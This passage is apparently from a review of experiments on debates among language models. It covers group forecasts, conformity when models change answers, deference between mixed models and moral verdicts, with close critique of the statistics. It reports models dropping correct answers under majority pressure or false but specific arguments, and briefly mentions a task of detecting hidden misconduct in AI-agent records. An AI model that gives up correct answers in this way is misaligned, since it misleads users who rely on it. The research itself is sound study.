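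The study did not test whether mixed groups improved more than same-model groups, although its conclusion about diversity depends on that comparison. Effects of similar size can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant result. In a rough test using the published figures, which treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the changes in mixed and same-model groups differ by 0.040 with shared information (p ≈ 0.01) and by 0.030 with divided information (p ≈ 0.27).

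The contrast when information is shared is fairly convincing, but half of it comes from same-model groups getting worse. Copies of Gemini account for nearly all of that decline. Their log loss rose from 0.651 to 0.703, while copies of GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed. The result may therefore reflect how Gemini responds to its own arguments more than how copies behave in general.

The experiment also can't show whether the best model would have beaten the mixed group. The text mentions 606 same-model observations, but the results tables contain 202, because each model's copies answered only a third of the questions. Copies of Claude had a log loss of about 0.44, much better than the mixed groups' losses, but their questions may have been easier.

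### When members have different evidence

Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each member had different information to contribute. The improvement was about the same whether or not they did, possibly because the information was of little use. Before any discussion, models with all three pieces of background were not significantly more accurate than models with none. Mixed groups with divided information had a lower log loss before discussion than mixed groups with shared information had after it, so differences unrelated to discussion were as large as its effect.

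A later experiment gave members more useful evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all saw the same half of the documents, and each also saw a different share of the other half. After one exchange, the Brier score fell from 0.206 to 0.178. When the copies exchanged only probabilities and yes-or-no labels, without reasons, the score was 0.211. Copies can therefore improve their forecasts by talking if they have different evidence and describe it to one another, which fits the account of private evidence in *PACE*.

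The size of the gain is less certain. Over three repeated runs, the score fell from 0.208 to 0.189 on average, so 0.178 was a lucky result. Some of the documents also contained the answer. Li and colleagues printed one discussion about whether a public sale of a cryptocurrency had attracted more than $1.8 billion in commitments. One copy cited a Polymarket page that already showed the outcome as "No", and a copy that had put the chance at 86% then lowered it to 11%. A legitimate source that gave the total as $1.39 billion also supported the change, but a real forecaster could not have read the result page.

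### Three small models and a jar of disks

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted a procedure that they and colleagues had used in earlier studies of people. They chose three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

1. Each model answers alone and writes a short justification.
2. The three enter a simulated chat room with instructions to deliberate and try to reach consensus. In each round, they write one message each, in random order. The target length is about seven words, and the chat lasts at most ten rounds.
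3. Each model reads the full conversation and privately answers again. It may keep its first answer, adopt the consensus or choose something else.

The members of a chat aren't shown one another's first answers or reasons, so they can learn each other's views only from the conversation.

In the first task, the models estimated how many small plastic disks were in a glass jar. Twelve groups discussed each of 14 photographs, which had true counts from 38 to 589, and 167 of the 168 groups reached a consensus. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true count. An estimate of twice the true count has an error of 0.09, and an estimate of ten times the true count has an error of 1.

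The average error of a single first estimate was 0.230. Averaging the three first estimates in each group reduced it to 0.195, and the consensus reduced it to 0.164. These last two errors correspond to estimates that were off by factors of about 2.8 and 2.5, so the groups were still poor at the task after discussion.

In another condition, each model saw the other two members' numbers and revised its estimate without a conversation. The revised estimates were more accurate than the first ones, but the consensus each group reached in conversation was more accurate than its estimate from this condition (p = 0.0014). Discussion therefore seems to have helped more than exchanging numbers alone. However, the conversation also gave the models many more turns, each with the photograph attached, so part of its advantage may come from re-examining the photograph.

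After the chat, the private estimates had an average error of 0.159, so a single model that had read the discussion was more accurate than the average of three models that hadn't. On all 14 photographs, the private estimates were at least as accurate as the consensus. The models therefore didn't return to their old answers in private after agreeing in public, though having the transcript in the prompt may have drawn them towards the group's number.

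### Reviewing papers and forecasting the World Cup

The second task used 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The conference had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the ratings with the conference's decisions. The consensus again had a lower Brier score than the average of the group's first ratings. The gain was less consistent than for the jars, at 0.25 standard deviations compared with 0.40. On 82 of the papers, the private ratings the models gave afterwards matched the consensus exactly.

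A Brier score is harder to interpret here because a rating is not a probability. A reviewer who gives a paper 7 out of 10 doesn't mean that it has a 70% chance of acceptance. The groups could have improved their Brier scores by settling on more extreme ratings, without becoming better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

In a third task, where the models looked for signs of hidden misconduct in records of an AI agent's work, the consensus was also more accurate than the group's average.

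The fourth task was to forecast the 2026 World Cup, with 12 questions about group winners and 32 about knockout matches. The models answered before each round and had no access to search. Their training data ended before the draw, so it contained nothing about recent form or injuries. For each event, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues recorded Polymarket's prices and compared the probability that the market's favorite would win according to the market, the models' first answers and the discussions.

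The probabilities that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list for each event give Brier scores of 0.184 for the averaged first forecasts, 0.176 for the averaged consensus forecasts and 0.165 for the market. The consensus was better than the first forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The researchers found no significant difference between the consensus and the market (p = 0.26) and describe the two as equivalent, but 44 events are too few to rule out a real advantage for the market. The consensus was 0.011 worse than the market and only 0.008 better than the first forecasts. The smaller difference was significant because it was more consistent from event to event.

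Much of the gain came from greater confidence in the favorites. Discussion raised the average probability of the favorite from 62.8% to 64.0%. Raising every first forecast by the same amount would have produced nearly half the improvement. Greater confidence helped in this tournament because the favorites won 35 times, while the market's probabilities implied about 30 wins. Adding five percentage points to every first forecast would have lowered the Brier score to 0.169 without any discussion, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

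About 70% of the improvement came from the 12 questions about group winners. The discussion raised the favorite's probability on all of them, and 11 of the favorites won. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also don't explain how they scored these questions when the models chose a team other than the favorite. A consensus consisted of one team and its probability, so it didn't determine how to split the remaining probability among the other three teams.

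### Simulated crowds and real conversations

The study's smallest p-values, down to 2 × 10⁻⁸³, greatly overstate the certainty of its results. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues simulated crowds by repeatedly drawing random samples from their data, some of first answers and others of consensus answers. They then tested whether the errors of the two kinds of crowd differed.

The simulated crowds reuse the same conversations about the same 14 jars, so drawing more of them makes the p-value smaller without adding information about how models behave. The test's z-value, which measures how far a result is from chance, is 19.35 if all 250 simulated crowds of one kind beat all 250 of the other, and 54.8 if the same happens with 2,000 of each. The main crowd comparisons in the four tasks have z-values between 19.1 and 19.4, which suggests that these values mostly reflect the number of simulated crowds.

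The paired tests are better evidence. They compare each group's consensus with the average of that group's own first answers, so every real conversation counts once. Pairing also removes differences in difficulty, since both answers concern the same jar or match. The p-values are much larger, about 10⁻⁷ for the jars, 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the papers and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the World Cup, but still support a gain.

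Even these tests treat twelve conversations about one photograph as independent, though something in the photograph that favored the consensus could affect all twelve. The event-by-event test for the World Cup avoids this problem by counting each event once. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues acknowledge that generating more answers can make any true difference statistically significant, and they base their claims on paired comparisons.

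### Copies and best members

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran the same chats among three copies of each model. On the jars, none of the three kinds of same-model group improved significantly on the average of its own first estimates (p = 0.22, 0.61 and 0.76). An equal-sized sample of mixed groups did (p = 0.0003). On 20 of the conference papers, mixed groups improved (p = 0.023), while the p-values for same-model groups were 0.098 for Claude, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT.

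As in Schneider and Schramm's study, the researchers did not directly test whether mixed groups gained more than groups of copies. The jar results make a difference plausible, because the standardized gain was 0.48 for mixed groups and at most 0.14 for copies. The evidence from the papers is much weaker, since p-values of 0.023 and 0.098 could both result from the same effect.

Copies may gain less from debate because their first estimates are too similar to leave much to discuss. Even so, three copies of Gemini were more accurate on the jars than the mixed groups, and so was the average of Gemini's independent estimates. Gemini alone also beat the mixed consensus on the World Cup (p = 0.0095), and Claude alone beat it on the conference papers.

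Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a mixed group is still useful because nobody knows in advance which member will be best. Gemini led on the jars and the World Cup but was the weakest of the three on the papers. This is a good reason to mix models when a task is new, but when answers to similar questions are available, a user can test the models first. A few photographs with known counts might have been enough to show that Gemini was best at estimating disks.

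### Why graded answers may favor discussion

Differences in how much output each method could use may explain why these gains differ from the small deficit that Ferreira and colleagues found for mixed debate. Ferreira and colleagues gave voting as many answers as debate, but Schneider and Schramm compared a discussion that used six forecasts with the median of three forecasts. In the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, a chat could add 30 messages to the three initial answers, with up to 900 tokens of private reasoning behind each. The models also received the photograph or paper again on every turn.

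A fair baseline for debate could use the same number of tokens on more forecasts or on a better choice of models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested five models on questions from the same Metaculus tournament, with no discussion between them. It found that the best combination of five forecasts took two from one model and one from each of three others.

Extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because copies of the same model followed the same procedures without improving. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports a similar result for copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions. An average of three independent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.159 and used about 15,000 tokens per question, while a debate scored 0.170 and used about 36,000. The differences between methods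 were not statistically significant, but the debate's extra tokens brought no visible benefit.

In some respects, averaging is an easier baseline for debate to beat than voting. Suppose a jar contains 300 disks and three models tend to estimate 100, 120 and 280. Their average is 167, and asking each model ten more times will leave it near 167, because the errors come from consistent bias. Debate can do better if the first two models revise their estimates toward the third's because its count was more careful. When a question has a fixed set of answers, a vote can be right even if many of the models are wrong, provided that their errors are scattered over different options.

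Averages of probabilities can also be too close to 50%. If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises the chance to 70%, their combined evidence implies about 84%, but their average is 70%. By discussing their evidence, they could learn that it is independent and should be combined. Statisticians can make a similar correction without discussion by moving the average further from 50%, but neither study of mixed groups included this method as a comparison.

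Graded scoring gives credit for changes that a test with fixed answers would miss. In the World Cup's knockout rounds, discussion improved the average Brier score from 0.184 to 0.181. But it did not move the average forecast across 50% in any of the 32 matches, so the predicted winners stayed the same, and 24 of them were correct.

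## Experiments on why models change their answers

A model in a debate may change its answer because another model gives a convincing reason, simply because the other models disagree with it, or because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Counting these changes can't distinguish the causes, so researchers vary what a model sees before it answers again.

### Reconsidering with and without the others

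In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o. The copies first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately and disagreed on 1,048. Each copy then answered 1,040 of the disputed questions again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer every time.

1. The copy saw its own first answer and an instruction to reconsider.
2. It also saw which options the other four had chosen.
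3. It also saw the other four's reasoning.

The experiment produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question. The answer changed in 36.98% of cases when the copy reconsidered alone, in 46.85% when it saw the other members' choices and in 50.56% when it also saw their reasoning. In 55.1% of the cases where a copy changed its answer after seeing the others' choices, it also changed its answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same option. Without the test of copies reconsidering alone, researchers would have attributed all of these changes to the other members.

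Hao and colleagues call a change strict conformity if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another member's answer when it saw the others' choices. This happened in 960 cases, or 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the copy kept its answer alone and 18.5% of all cases. In another 487 cases, the copy adopted another member's answer only after reading the reasoning. Strict conformity can still be sensible, because if a copy is unsure and three others choose the same option, their choices are some evidence for it even without an explanation.

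Chance affects these categories because each copy had only one attempt per condition. In 581 cases, a copy changed its answer when reconsidering alone but kept it when it saw the others' choices. Some of these copies may have kept their answer because another copy agreed with them, but others probably answered differently by chance. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs of first attempts made under identical conditions, even at a temperature of 0. Some of the 960 apparent cases of conformity must also be due to chance, and a second round of reconsidering alone would have shown roughly how many.

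The wording of the instruction also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider, perhaps because "reconsider" suggests that the first answer was wrong.

### Reasons work for wrong answers too

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Of the 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The changes that required reasoning were no better, with 146 from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

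These counts understate how well the copies distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because a copy can adopt the right answer only if another member gives it. In 49.2% of the cases where a copy gave a stable wrong answer alone, none of the other four members was right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared copies that were right with copies that were wrong but had at least one other member that was right. They adjusted the rates for differences in the number of supporters between the two kinds of copy.

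| What the copy saw | Right copies that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong copies that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The others' choices | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Their choices and reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |

The copies favored right answers by about 9 points when they saw only the choices and by about 8 points when they also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made the copies more likely to switch, but no better at switching to right answers.

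The number of supporters had a much larger effect. A copy that was the only one with the right answer switched to a wrong one 68.4% of the time after seeing the others' choices and 95.9% of the time after reading their reasoning. With three supporters, the rates were 6.3% and 6.5%. The rate of harmful changes therefore depends on how many members are right, contrary to the assumption behind the flip threshold in *PACE*. Only 98 cases involved a copy that was right, stable and alone, but these are the cases where discussion could improve most on a vote.

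In a further test, the researchers chose the other members' answers themselves and showed those answers, without reasoning, to copies that had started with a wrong answer. The copies switched to the right answer 5.6% of the time when none of the other four members gave it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did.

GPT-4o was much less likely to follow a majority on questions that were easy for it. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which it had first answered correctly, then showed it the same wrong answer from three members and the right answer from one. It switched to the wrong answer only 4.05% of the time. At least 86% of the 14,055 cases came from questions on which the five copies had originally agreed. On questions where the copies had disagreed, those that were right and had one other copy agreeing with them switched to a wrong answer 41.6% of the time.

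Reading one another's reasoning made the majority no more accurate than reconsidering alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after the copies reconsidered alone. It was also right 77.35% of the time after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

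### How other models responded

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and copies of Qwen3-Plus. The table shows the MMLU-Pro results. The rates of strict conformity for these two models are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Disputed questions | Changed when reconsidering alone | Strict conformity among stable cases | Corrective | Harmful | Wrong to wrong |
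|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% | 40 | 39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% | 39 | 37 | 93 |

The models differed most in how often they changed their answers when reconsidering alone. Qwen3-Plus did so in 74.1% of cases, but in only 47.8% when it saw the others' choices, so seeing those choices seems to have steadied it. For both newer models, conformity corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. On GPQA Diamond, it corrected more than it made wrong for all three models, but the counts were small (40 corrected and 26 made wrong for GPT-4o, 16 and 11 for DeepSeek, and 12 and 6 for Qwen).

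The researchers also tested what kind of message makes a model adopt a wrong answer. In 500 cases, they told the model that its first answer had been the correct option and showed it a wrong answer from one other member. The "empty explanation" in the table consists of claims such as that the option fits the overall context, without any mention of the problem. The last row uses a plausible but false argument about the specific question. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

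| Message from the other member | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| An empty explanation | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A false but specific explanation | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The false but specific explanation was the most effective message for all three models. A model can therefore respond to the content of an argument and still end up wrong. The empty explanation had no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. In a repeat with 145 of the cases, the effect on GPT-4o was only 2 points.

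The researchers drew the cases from questions on which other members' reasoning had already misled GPT-4o, so its high rates don't show that it is the easiest of the three models to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, the wrong answer was also GPT-4o's original answer, although the prompt said otherwise.

### Reasoning from unrelated problems

Including the other members' reasoning also makes a prompt much longer, which could change a model's answer regardless of the reasoning's content. *The Cost of Consensus* tested this with groups of ten copies of one model, so it did not test mixed groups. In an ordinary debate, each copy read shortened reasoning from the other nine before each of two revisions. In one control, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems instead. In another, each copy revised its answer alone.

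The tests were GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and a set of difficult MMLU questions on subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The table gives the accuracy of each group's vote in percent.

| Test | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
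| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard MMLU | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate was less accurate than reconsidering alone in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. In five of the six, it was also less accurate than reading reasoning about unrelated problems, which may have helped a little by showing useful steps of arithmetic. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used a similar control, models did slightly better with the real messages than with the irrelevant ones. Relevant reasoning therefore isn't always harmful, but neither experiment found that it helped much.

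Relevant reasoning clearly increased agreement. After the Qwen copies debated the MMLU questions, an average of 90.1% gave the most common answer, compared with 80.5% after seeing unrelated reasoning and 81.7% after reconsidering alone. The extra agreement therefore came from what the other copies wrote about the question rather than the length of the prompt.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard probably happened because the long prompts confused the model, not because its copies conformed. In debate, the copies abandoned 70.0% of their right answers. Conformity should have raised agreement, but agreement was lower than when they reconsidered alone (42.3% compared with 55.2%). The limit of 350 tokens per response on GSM-Hard may also have contributed. The same limit had caused so many badly formatted answers on the MMLU questions, especially from Ministral, that the researchers raised it to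 1,024 there.

### Groups of unequal models

In a mixed group, a strong model may also follow a weaker one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models answered 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of MMLU questions correctly, and they ranked in the same order on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. In each of five runs, the groups debated 100 questions from each test for two rounds. The table shows how much more or less accurate, in percentage points, each group's vote was after debate than a vote on its first answers.

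| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 comparisons, including all seven on CommonsenseQA. For the two groups with a GPT majority, the changes were small, and most were no larger than the standard errors of the scores. Among groups where the stronger model was in the majority, the group of two Llama models and one Mistral model had the clearest losses, at 6.8 to 8.2 points. The Mistral model explains only part of this loss, because a group of three Llama copies also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points.

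The researchers plot how often members abandoned right answers but don't give totals. Members were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it, and those that had kept a right answer in the first round were less likely to keep it in the second. The researchers didn't include a control in which the models reconsidered alone, so some of these changes may be due to instability.

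It is also unclear how often strong members followed weak ones, because the analysis counts how many members agreed with a model but doesn't record which ones. The votes give only a hint. When GPT-4o mini debates two Mistral models, the vote can get worse even if GPT-4o mini never changes its answer, because the Mistral models can come to agree with each other. But when two copies of GPT-4o mini agree on the right answer, the vote can become wrong only if at least one of them changes. The groups with two copies lost at most 2.2 points, so on balance the stronger model doesn't seem to have followed the weaker one often.

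### Strength, diversity and majorities in logic puzzles

Debate looks far more successful in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). The models had to solve puzzles by working out each character's role from what the characters said. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The models discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model revised its whole solution. At the end, the program took a vote on each character's role.

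The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Much of this gain probably came from weak members adopting a strong member's solution. On the four-character puzzles, the average member was initially right 35.3% of the time, twice as often as a vote over the first answers. If both figures count complete solutions, then on at least 54% of these puzzles exactly one of the three members began with the right solution. That vote was therefore a poor baseline, and the best member alone might have done much better.

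The debate also gave every member at least four chances to revise its solution, and the study had no control in which members revised alone. Wu and colleagues' results therefore show that the whole procedure helped, but not how much of the improvement came from persuasion and how much from additional work on the puzzle.

In a statistical analysis of 745 debates, the accuracy of the first answers best predicted the final accuracy. Larger groups also did better, but the researchers had enlarged them by adding the strongest model. Groups without a clear majority at the start ended up more accurate than otherwise similar groups, which suggests that early disagreement helped.

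Wu and colleagues report a modest but consistent benefit from diversity. They compared three copies of GPT-5 nano with a team of GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the mixed team did better. But that may be because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are better at these puzzles than the copies they replaced. A team of three weak copies performed poorly no matter how the researchers arranged the discussion.

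Members that began in a majority with the right answer kept it more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a majority with a wrong answer seldom corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models defer to the majority, but a weak model might also fail to find its mistake working alone. Of all the changes the researchers tracked, these corrections had the strongest positive association with the final score.

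The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to rate the members' arguments. Members that followed highly rated arguments ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were usually right less than 55% of the time. However, the ratings partly reflect which members were right, because DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to give the highest marks to arguments that led to correct behavior. This makes the result weaker evidence of persuasion by sound reasons than it would be if the ratings were independent of the answers.

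### Attempts to reduce conformity

One remedy is to hide from a model which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) extended the mathematical model from their earlier paper, *Debate or Vote*, in which members add weight to every answer they see. In the new version, a member can add different amounts for its own previous answer and another member's. Suppose it starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on the other's. If it adds one to each, it will repeat its own answer with probability 7/12, or 58%. If it adds one to its own but four to the other's, it will follow the other member with probability 8/15, or 53%.

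Choi and colleagues measured this bias in cases where two copies of a model disagreed. They subtracted the share of cases in which a copy repeated its own answer from the share in which it adopted the other's. When the copies are identical, neither answer should have an advantage on average, so the difference should be close to zero. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the difference was 0.608 on MMLU when the prompt showed which answer was the copy's own. Without these labels it was 0.024, so nearly all of the preference came from the labels. Most of the models they tested favored the other copy's answers, but a Mistral model favored its own on GSM8K.

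Removing this bias does not necessarily improve accuracy. An answer from another copy of the same model is, on average, as likely to be right as the model's own, so replacing one with the other changes accuracy little. In a mixed group, a weak model may even benefit from following a stronger one. The labels in this experiment identified the model's own answer but not the developer of the model that wrote the other, so the result can't show whether knowing the developer affects how a model treats an answer.

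Instructions about tone had a larger effect on the discussion. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight prompts with Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts ranged from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and readily disagrees, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony ahead of accuracy. Groups did worst when every member was very agreeable and best when they combined peacemakers with troublemakers. A group therefore needs some members that will change their answers, since a wrong member that never yields can't be corrected. In debates before a judge, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

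Yao and colleagues also recorded how often members of a group disagreed at the start, with at least one of them right, and then did not all end with the right answer. Without instructions about tone, two Qwen models and one Llama model failed on 27.5% of such MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 31.7% for three Qwen copies. The two groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 73.0% and 72.1%. The failure rate doesn't measure conformity, because it counts even cases where two members end up right and one stays wrong, which still give the right vote.

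Telling models that only accuracy matters did not make them less likely to abandon right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the researchers told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximize its total. In many cases, the models then abandoned right answers more often.

Hao and colleagues tried a more specific instruction. They told GPT-4o not to change its answer merely because others disagreed, but only if it could find a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative was better. They gave this instruction in the 20% of cases where a statistical model predicted that a copy was most likely to adopt another member's answer. Harmful flips fell by 1.4 percentage points and corrective flips by 2.1 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0.

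The same instruction worked much better when the researchers gave it only to copies that had started with the right answer and kept that answer when they reconsidered alone. Among the 294 such cases with the highest predicted risk, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But the researchers needed the answer key to select these cases.

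## Experiments on moral and political questions

Moral and political questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can't tell whether a model that changes its position has corrected a mistake or made one. They can only record how often models change position and whose position they adopt. Two studies of groups that mixed models from different developers suggest very different rates of change. In one, some models abandoned their first verdict in more than a quarter of debates. In the other, models ended with their original choice more than 90% of the time.

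### Assigning blame in everyday disputes

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. In one, a 17-year-old refuses to spend time with a half-sister his father recently discovered. The models had five possible verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell.

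In the first version of the experiment, two models judged each post separately. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation, and both answered again, for up to four rounds. The instructions gave priority to finding the correct verdict. They allowed the models to change their verdicts, but not merely to reach agreement. All figures in the table are percentages of the 1,000 posts.

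| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT-4.1 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

The three shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong.

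These revision rates include posts on which the models agreed at once, which ended the debate. Claude changed its verdict in 83% of its disputes with GPT-4.1, and Gemini in 89%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 9% of its disputes with Claude and 1% of those with Gemini. When the models reached agreement, they nearly always settled on GPT-4.1's first verdict. This happened in at least 214 of the 245 disputes that GPT-4.1 settled with Claude and at least 284 of the 290 it settled with Gemini.

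The models started from different views. GPT-4.1 initially blamed only the other party on 79% of posts in one set of debates and 85% in the other, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Over all 1,000 posts, at least 82% of the debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini ended with both models agreeing on GPT-4.1's initial verdict. A user who wanted a second opinion would have found little of one in the consensus answer.

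Some of the changes were probably not due to persuasion. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 posts when it faced GPT-4.1, but only 290 disputes ended in agreement, so on at least 122 posts it changed its verdict and still disagreed with GPT-4.1 at the end. One three-model debate was about a man who did not want to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland with his girlfriend. Gemini first blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed neither. In the third round, Gemini decided that both were to blame, a verdict neither of the other models had given. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and had no control in which a model reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues found that reconsidering alone can account for many changed answers on exam questions.

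### Speaking in turn

In the second version, the models answered one after another and could read the verdicts already given in the same round. GPT-4.1, which had rarely changed its verdicts in the first version, now followed the first speaker. It agreed with Claude in the first round on nearly 90% of posts when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 on only about 40% when the order was reversed. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed with either model about 90% of the time.

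Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of the posts when they answered separately. If reading GPT-4.1's verdict first had no effect on Claude, the two should have agreed about as often. Claude's lower rate of agreement suggests that reading the verdict made it more likely to disagree, though the instructions also differed slightly between the two versions.

Revision rates are a weaker measure of influence when models take turns, because the second speaker can conform to the first in its initial verdict, which doesn't count as a revision. GPT-4.1 still revised more often when the models took turns than when both replied at once. In debates among all three models, it revised more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

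To separate these effects, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score:

θ + φ + αs + γ₁n₁ + γ₂n₂

Here θ is the language model's general preference for the verdict and φ is how strongly the post suggests it. The value of s is 1 if the language model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. n₁ is the number of times the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds, and n₂ is the number of times it has appeared in the current one. A verdict's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The table converts the estimates of α, γ₁ and γ₂ into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

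| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

An odds ratio of 9.20 means that if GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict half the time, it gives that verdict 90% of the time when another model has just given it. GPT-4.1 therefore tends to follow a verdict it reads before answering and to keep one it has already given. Gemini's ratio of 0.99 for earlier rounds and its low tendency to repeat itself also suggest that many of its revisions came from instability rather than deference.

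When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the debates ended with only the other party blamed for more than 70% of the posts. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The instructions changed how often the models revised their verdicts, but not which model revised most. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that agreement was as important as correctness, all three, especially GPT-4.1, revised more often in the simultaneous debates, but they reached agreement no more often. When the researchers told each model to convince its opponent, the models revised their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often.

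A model can resist revising its verdicts and still be independent of earlier speakers. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely revised its verdicts and was also less likely to repeat one that another model had just given. Models can also revise often without reaching agreement. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdicts more than any other model, at a rate of 45%, but failed to agree with its partner on 28–31% of posts, compared with 8–15% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

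### The values behind the verdicts

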